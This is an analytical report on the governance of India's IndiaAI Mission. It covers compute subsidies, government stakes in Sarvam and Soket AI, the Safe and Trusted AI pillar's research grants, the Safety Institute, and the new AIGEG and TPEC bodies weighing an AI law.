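The January 2025 call for AI models required more judgment. MeitY said it would assess the team's ability, the technical approach, the timetable, the proposed uses, compliance with data protection and IT law, the prospects for growth, and the budget, but it did not publish weights for these criteria. It also promised to accept proposals continuously and evaluate them in the order they arrived. Because chips were scarce, an excellent proposal might arrive after they had already gone to others.

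Singh said at a conference on 27 February 2025 that professors from Berkeley, Stanford and other institutions were helping to judge the first 67 proposals because the ministry "may not have the same level of expertise". Many were volunteers of Indian origin. Storyboard18 (2025) reported that he expected the evaluation to take a month. Bringing in outside experts was sensible, but MeitY does not appear to have published their names or the scores they gave. The public therefore cannot check whether a reviewer had ties to an applicant, or whether officials followed the reviewers' advice.

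The number of proposals kept growing, from 187 by the middle of March to more than 500 by July, when Bose (2025) reported on the programme in *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. The word "backs" in the headline is misleading, because the Mission eventually chose twelve teams, fewer than one in forty.

Those teams can now get much better terms than ordinary users. In January 2025 the Mission offered to cover up to 40% of computing costs. By June 2026 it was covering the selected teams' actual computing costs, plus 25% of that sum for data, staff and other expenses, according to Asianet Newsable. For a project with ₹100 crore of computing costs, this would raise the Mission's contribution from at most ₹40 crore to ₹125 crore. It is not public who approved the change or whether it applies to work the first teams had already done.

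### The stakes in Sarvam and Soket AI

The Mission gives some of its support in return for equity. The call for models allowed it to make equity investments by agreement, and it has since done something similar with Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that was one of the first teams chosen. In June 2026, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, citing The Economic Times, reported that Sarvam had issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are loans that must later turn into shares, in exchange for subsidised computing. Officials expected them to become a 1–2% stake during a funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion, which would make the stake worth $15–30 million.

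An unnamed official said the government should get something of value for its support, even when it does not invest cash. This seems fair to taxpayers, but it also gives the division a financial interest in companies whose requests for computing it judges. The same report says the government covers up to 40% of the selected companies' GPU costs, which does not match the more generous terms Asianet Newsable described that month. Sarvam may have received its support under the earlier terms.

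The Mission took a more prominent role in Soket AI, another of the twelve teams. On 1 December 2026, Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026) reported that the Mission had led the company's first major funding round, which also included a Bajaj Finance venture and several other private investors. Soket released its 26-billion-parameter model, EKA-1, for download the same day.

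The Mission led Soket's funding round, but probably contributed mostly computing rather than cash. CFi.CN's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), a short report on a Chinese financial news site, attributes about $21 million of the total to computing and storage and only $6 million to private investors. Soket had no paying customers at the time, and the report adds that the 20-person company had spent two years looking for venture capital to build a foundation model, while most investors preferred startups making applications. If this is right, the Mission supplied more than three-quarters of the round for a project that private investors had largely turned down. Whether that was a reasonable use of public money or an expensive mistake depends on whether those investors were too cautious.

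Neither report identifies the person or committee that approved the Mission's part in the round. The decision may have followed from Soket's selection as a model developer, with PMEC approving the chips, or the division or MeitY may have made a separate investment decision. It is also unclear whether the support came from the Compute, Foundation Models or Startup Financing pillar, and whether the government will receive shares, as it expects to from Sarvam.

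## The Safe and Trusted AI pillar and the national AI governance bodies

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar is mainly a small research fund that awards grants through calls for proposals on set themes. Broader questions, such as whether India needs an AI law, go to two bodies that the government created in April 2026. Neither body has a formal say over the Mission, but the same minister and the same senior official are in charge of both bodies and the Mission.

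### The thirteen projects

The first call drew more than 2,000 proposals across eight themes, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects eight projects to enhance ethical AI development*. MeitY chose one project per theme. The second call opened on 10 December 2024. MeitY told Parliament that its five themes were watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment and management, stress testing, and deepfake detection. The call drew more than 400 proposals, and IndiaAI announced five winners ten months after it opened, in the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

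| Call | Theme | Organisations | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Making generative models "forget" things they have learned |
| First | Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Artificial data that reduces bias in datasets |
| First | Bias mitigation | NIT Raipur | Bias in healthcare systems |
| First | Explainable AI | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Explainable and private AI for security uses |
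| First | Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) | Machine learning that protects personal data |
| First | Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Tools for assessing a model's fairness |
| First | Algorithm auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source auditing toolkit |
| First | Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Track-LLM, for transparency and risk in language models |
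| Second | Deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya, a detection and governance framework |
| Second | Deepfake detection | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic service | AI Vishleshak, for fake video, audio and signatures |
| Second | Deepfake detection | IIT Kharagpur | Detecting fake voices in real time |
| Second | Bias mitigation | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Gender bias in language models for agriculture |
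| Second | Penetration testing | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, for finding security weaknesses in generative AI |

Most of the projects are led by or involve an IIT, IIIT or NIT, which are publicly backed technical institutes. Three of the five later projects are about deepfakes, and none comes under the watermarking or risk assessment themes, although MeitY had asked for proposals on both. The proposals on those themes may have been weak, or the selectors may have had other priorities.

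The projects deal mostly with bias, privacy, fake media and the security of AI tools, which are real problems in India. But no project is clearly about the dangers of the most capable models, such as their use in cyberattacks or people losing control of them, although the government's guidelines list both as risks.

Split evenly among 13 projects, the pillar's ₹20.46 crore comes to ₹1.57 crore each, or about $190,000 at the exchange rate on the day of the Cabinet's approval. This is an upper limit on the average grant, because the money also has to cover other work. The announcement of the second group does not give the size of any grant.

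The announcement says a "multi-stakeholder committee" carried out the technical evaluation of the second round, but does not name its members. MeitY's answers to Parliament about the first round do not say who made the choices. The same information is missing for PMEC, the committee that approves large computing requests, though much less money is involved here.

Vaishnaw said that deepfake detectors under development at IIT Jodhpur can already achieve high accuracy, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the test, since detectors often do much worse on fakes made with tools not covered in their training.

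### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

In December 2024 MeitY told the Rajya Sabha that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies on how an AI safety institute should work. Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, at the same event as the results of the first GPU tender. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which the Mission hosts the hub and universities, research bodies and companies carry out projects under the pillar.

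In May 2025, IndiaAI invited partners to apply, and it later extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July. Each partner would set up a "cell", and the institute would divide the technical work among the cells by expertise. The institute's mandate is to develop Indian tools and benchmarks for AI risks, write guidelines and frameworks, run training, and prepare the country for the next generation of AI systems.

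It is hard to tell how much of this exists. The announcement and the call for partners do not name a head or give a budget, and there seems to be no readily available list of the partners IndiaAI chose. Kalika Bali was IndiaAI's adviser on Safe and Trusted AI in 2025, but that may not be the same job as running the institute. The institute is part of the pillar, so its money presumably comes from the same ₹20.46 crore, which would leave less for the 13 projects.

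Vaishnaw called the institute "a virtual network of institutions, each working on a specific challenge", and gave IIT Jodhpur's work on deepfakes as an example. IIT Jodhpur also has two of the pillar's grants. The institute's research and the pillar's projects may therefore be largely the same work, and adding them together could count it twice.

Some observers do not think India has a proper safety institute yet. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), published in October 2026, defines such institutes as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. The government's institute was 20 months old by then. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks the same month, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Developing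 benchmarks is part of the institute's mandate. Vatsa's university receives money from the pillar, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as an outsider's.

A network can start quickly, use existing laboratories and cover many Indian languages. It is less suited to testing a new model from a large foreign company, because that takes a permanent team, a lot of computing power and usually the developer's cooperation.

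### The Governance Guidelines of November 2025

MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. The government had set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser in 2023, and a subcommittee of that group wrote the first draft. The draft received more than 2,500 public submissions, and in July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee to review them and write the final text.

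Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the drafting committee. Its list of members has ten other names:

- Abhishek Singh and Kavita Bhatia, then the Mission's chief executive and chief operating officer
- Kalika Bali and Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan, also of IndiaAI
- Abhishek Aggarwal of MeitY
- Avinash Agarwal of the Department of Telecommunications
- Debjani Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty, fellows at NITI Aayog
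- Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal
- Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry

Five of the eleven therefore worked for MeitY or its IndiaAI division. MeitY released the document "under the IndiaAI Mission", so the programme that promotes AI in India also produced the main national document on governing it.

The committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. It argued that many harms are already illegal. Criminal law and the Information Technology Act cover people who use deepfakes to impersonate others, and the data protection law covers companies that train models on personal data without consent. The committee preferred specific amendments where existing law falls short. One of its examples was the ban on prenatal sex determination, which may need an update because AI can analyse medical scans.

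For other risks, the committee recommended voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and transparency reports. Companies that adopt them might get public recognition or access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products with some legal protection. The committee expected some of the voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matures. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents, where organisations could report problems without fear of penalties.

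The committee proposed a new AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser and including regulators, to coordinate policy across government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise the group. The existing Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. Sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India in finance, would keep their enforcement powers. The committee did not propose giving the institute the power to make companies hand over models for testing.

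### AIGEG and TPEC

The government announced the first of the new bodies on 16 April 2026 under a longer name, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). The added word, "Economic", reflects a second influence, the Economic Survey, which is the finance ministry's yearly review of the economy. The Survey had called for an authority to align the spread of AI with jobs and social stability, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. Vikaspedia, a government information portal, lists the group's ten seats. The last column compares them with the drafting committee's suggestions, which the committee called illustrative.

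| Seat | Role | In the 2025 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Minister of Electronics and IT (Ashwini Vaishnaw) | Chair | MeitY was, but not as chair |
| Minister of State for Electronics and IT (Jitin Prasada) | Vice-chair | MeitY was, but not as vice-chair |
| Principal Scientific Adviser | Member | Yes, as chair |
| Chief Economic Adviser | Member | No |
| Chief executive of NITI Aayog | Member | Yes |
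| Secretary, Department of Telecommunications | Member | Yes |
| Secretary, Department of Economic Affairs | Member | No |
| Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Member | Yes |
| Representative of the National Security Council Secretariat | Member | No |
| Secretary, MeitY | Member and convener | Yes |

The biggest change is that MeitY's minister, Vaishnaw, chairs the group, whereas the drafting committee wanted a scientific adviser from outside the ministry. MeitY also supplies the vice-chair and the convener. A minister is probably better able than an adviser to get other departments to act, but a group under Vaishnaw is less likely to criticise a programme that he also runs.

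AIGEG leaves out the regulators that the committee had suggested including, which were the telecom and competition regulators, the Data Protection Board and sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank. These regulators would have to enforce much of what AIGEG decides. The home and foreign ministries also have no seats. The labour ministry has none either, although AIGEG has to assess which jobs AI will affect and plan for the consequences. State governments, trade unions, consumer groups and civil society organisations are also without seats.

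TPEC followed almost at once. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates it to 13 April, while Lokmat Times' *MeitY forms tech-policy panel to guide AI governance group* (2026) reports that MeitY announced it on 18 April. MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan chairs the panel. The other members are Ravindran, who chaired the drafting committee; Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar; and representatives of three industry bodies. Nasscom covers software and services, the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) covers data protection and cybersecurity, and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT) covers hardware.

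The drafting committee wanted TPEC to have a broader membership, with experts in law, public policy and national security as well as engineering. The industry bodies may send people with some of that knowledge, but they represent companies that any new rules would affect, and no member represents the public. TPEC can only advise. It briefs AIGEG on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation and developments abroad, and helps with India's positions in international talks.

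### Whether either body controls the Mission

AIGEG's job is to coordinate policy. Its nine terms of reference include overseeing "national initiatives" on AI governance, studying risks and legal gaps, and sorting possible uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Neither its terms nor TPEC's cover approving the Mission's budget, choosing its grant recipients or appointing its staff, so on paper neither body has any authority over the IndiaAI division.

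AIGEG may still influence how the Mission spends its money. Soon after the government created the group, unnamed officials said they expected it to steer most funding towards a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). This plan does not appear in the terms of reference, and it would be a big change for the Mission, whose two largest pillars mainly support training large models.

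If AIGEG sets such priorities, Vaishnaw and Krishnan can carry them out through MeitY, which already funds and supervises the division. The Secretary of the Department of Economic Affairs could also have influence, because that department prepares the Union Budget. But these officials had their powers over money before AIGEG existed.

### From voluntary measures to a possible law

The government's view of AI legislation changed within a year. On 19 December 2025 it told the Rajya Sabha that a single law covering all sectors was not needed at that stage. By late April 2026, officials expected AIGEG to push for a legal framework covering every AI company that operates in India. In July, Krishnan said existing laws had dealt with the first problems but India might need a dedicated AI law, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). The drafting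 committee had listed new laws among its long-term actions.

Both AIGEG and TPEC have discussed what a law should contain. The most detailed account comes from AskFuzz, an automated news summary that draws on Business Standard and should be treated with some caution. It lists rules on synthetic media, consent for the use of data, ownership of data that models process, and a risk framework for companies launching new AI services.

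A central question is "safe harbour", the legal protection that internet platforms have from liability for what their users post. It normally applies only if the platform does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change the content. A chatbot writes its own answers, and the drafting committee doubted that the protection would cover many such systems. An official quoted in the summary went further and called it unfair for AI companies to argue that they are not responsible for what a tool produces because they only provide it.

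On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into the technology. He also wanted industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with risks (Prokerala, 2026, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*). On 23 October he said that AI's risks now justified a law but did not explain what had changed his mind (EconoTimes, 2026, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*).

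MeitY's consultation paper missed its deadline. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry blamed the delay on recent progress in AI. Such progress is a reasonable cause for rewriting a paper, but it is unlikely to slow down while the ministry finishes this one.

### Is the pillar too small, and too close to MeitY?

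The Safe and Trusted AI pillar received 0.2% of the Mission's budget, although Krishnan wrote in the foreword to the Guidelines that the "success of all Mission pillars rests upon this foundational layer" of safety and trust. If the reported figures are correct, the Mission's support for Soket AI alone was worth more than eight times the pillar's five-year budget.

India can spend more on AI safety than the pillar's ₹20.46 crore. Researchers can apply separately for subsidised GPUs, and regulators and the national cybersecurity agency have their own budgets. Much of the pillar's research also needs people more than chips. But these resources do not provide a team that can test the most capable models, and the pillar could not pay for one for long.

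MeitY funds Indian AI models, may soon own shares in their developers, hosts the institute meant to study their risks, and leads both bodies now discussing the law, which raises a concern about independence. Officials who want the Mission to succeed may be slow to publicise a serious fault in a model it paid for. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as businesses. This matters for the Mission because many of the projects it supports belong to government bodies.

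The government argues that strict rules would burden a young industry before anyone knew which harms were common in India. Voluntary measures can change quickly and provide evidence for later laws, and independent regulators can already punish companies that break existing laws. This was a fair argument in 2025, particularly for small startups using AI in low-risk ways, but it is weaker for the most capable models, where waiting for evidence could allow very serious harm. The drafting committee acknowledged that voluntary measures cannot be legally enforced and that existing laws work only if regulators enforce them promptly.

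A new law would not necessarily solve either problem, because Parliament could impose strong duties on AI companies and still leave the testing to an institute with a tiny budget inside the ministry that promotes those companies. Giving the institute its own budget, a named head and the freedom to publish its findings would address much of the criticism, and the government could probably do most of that without legislation.
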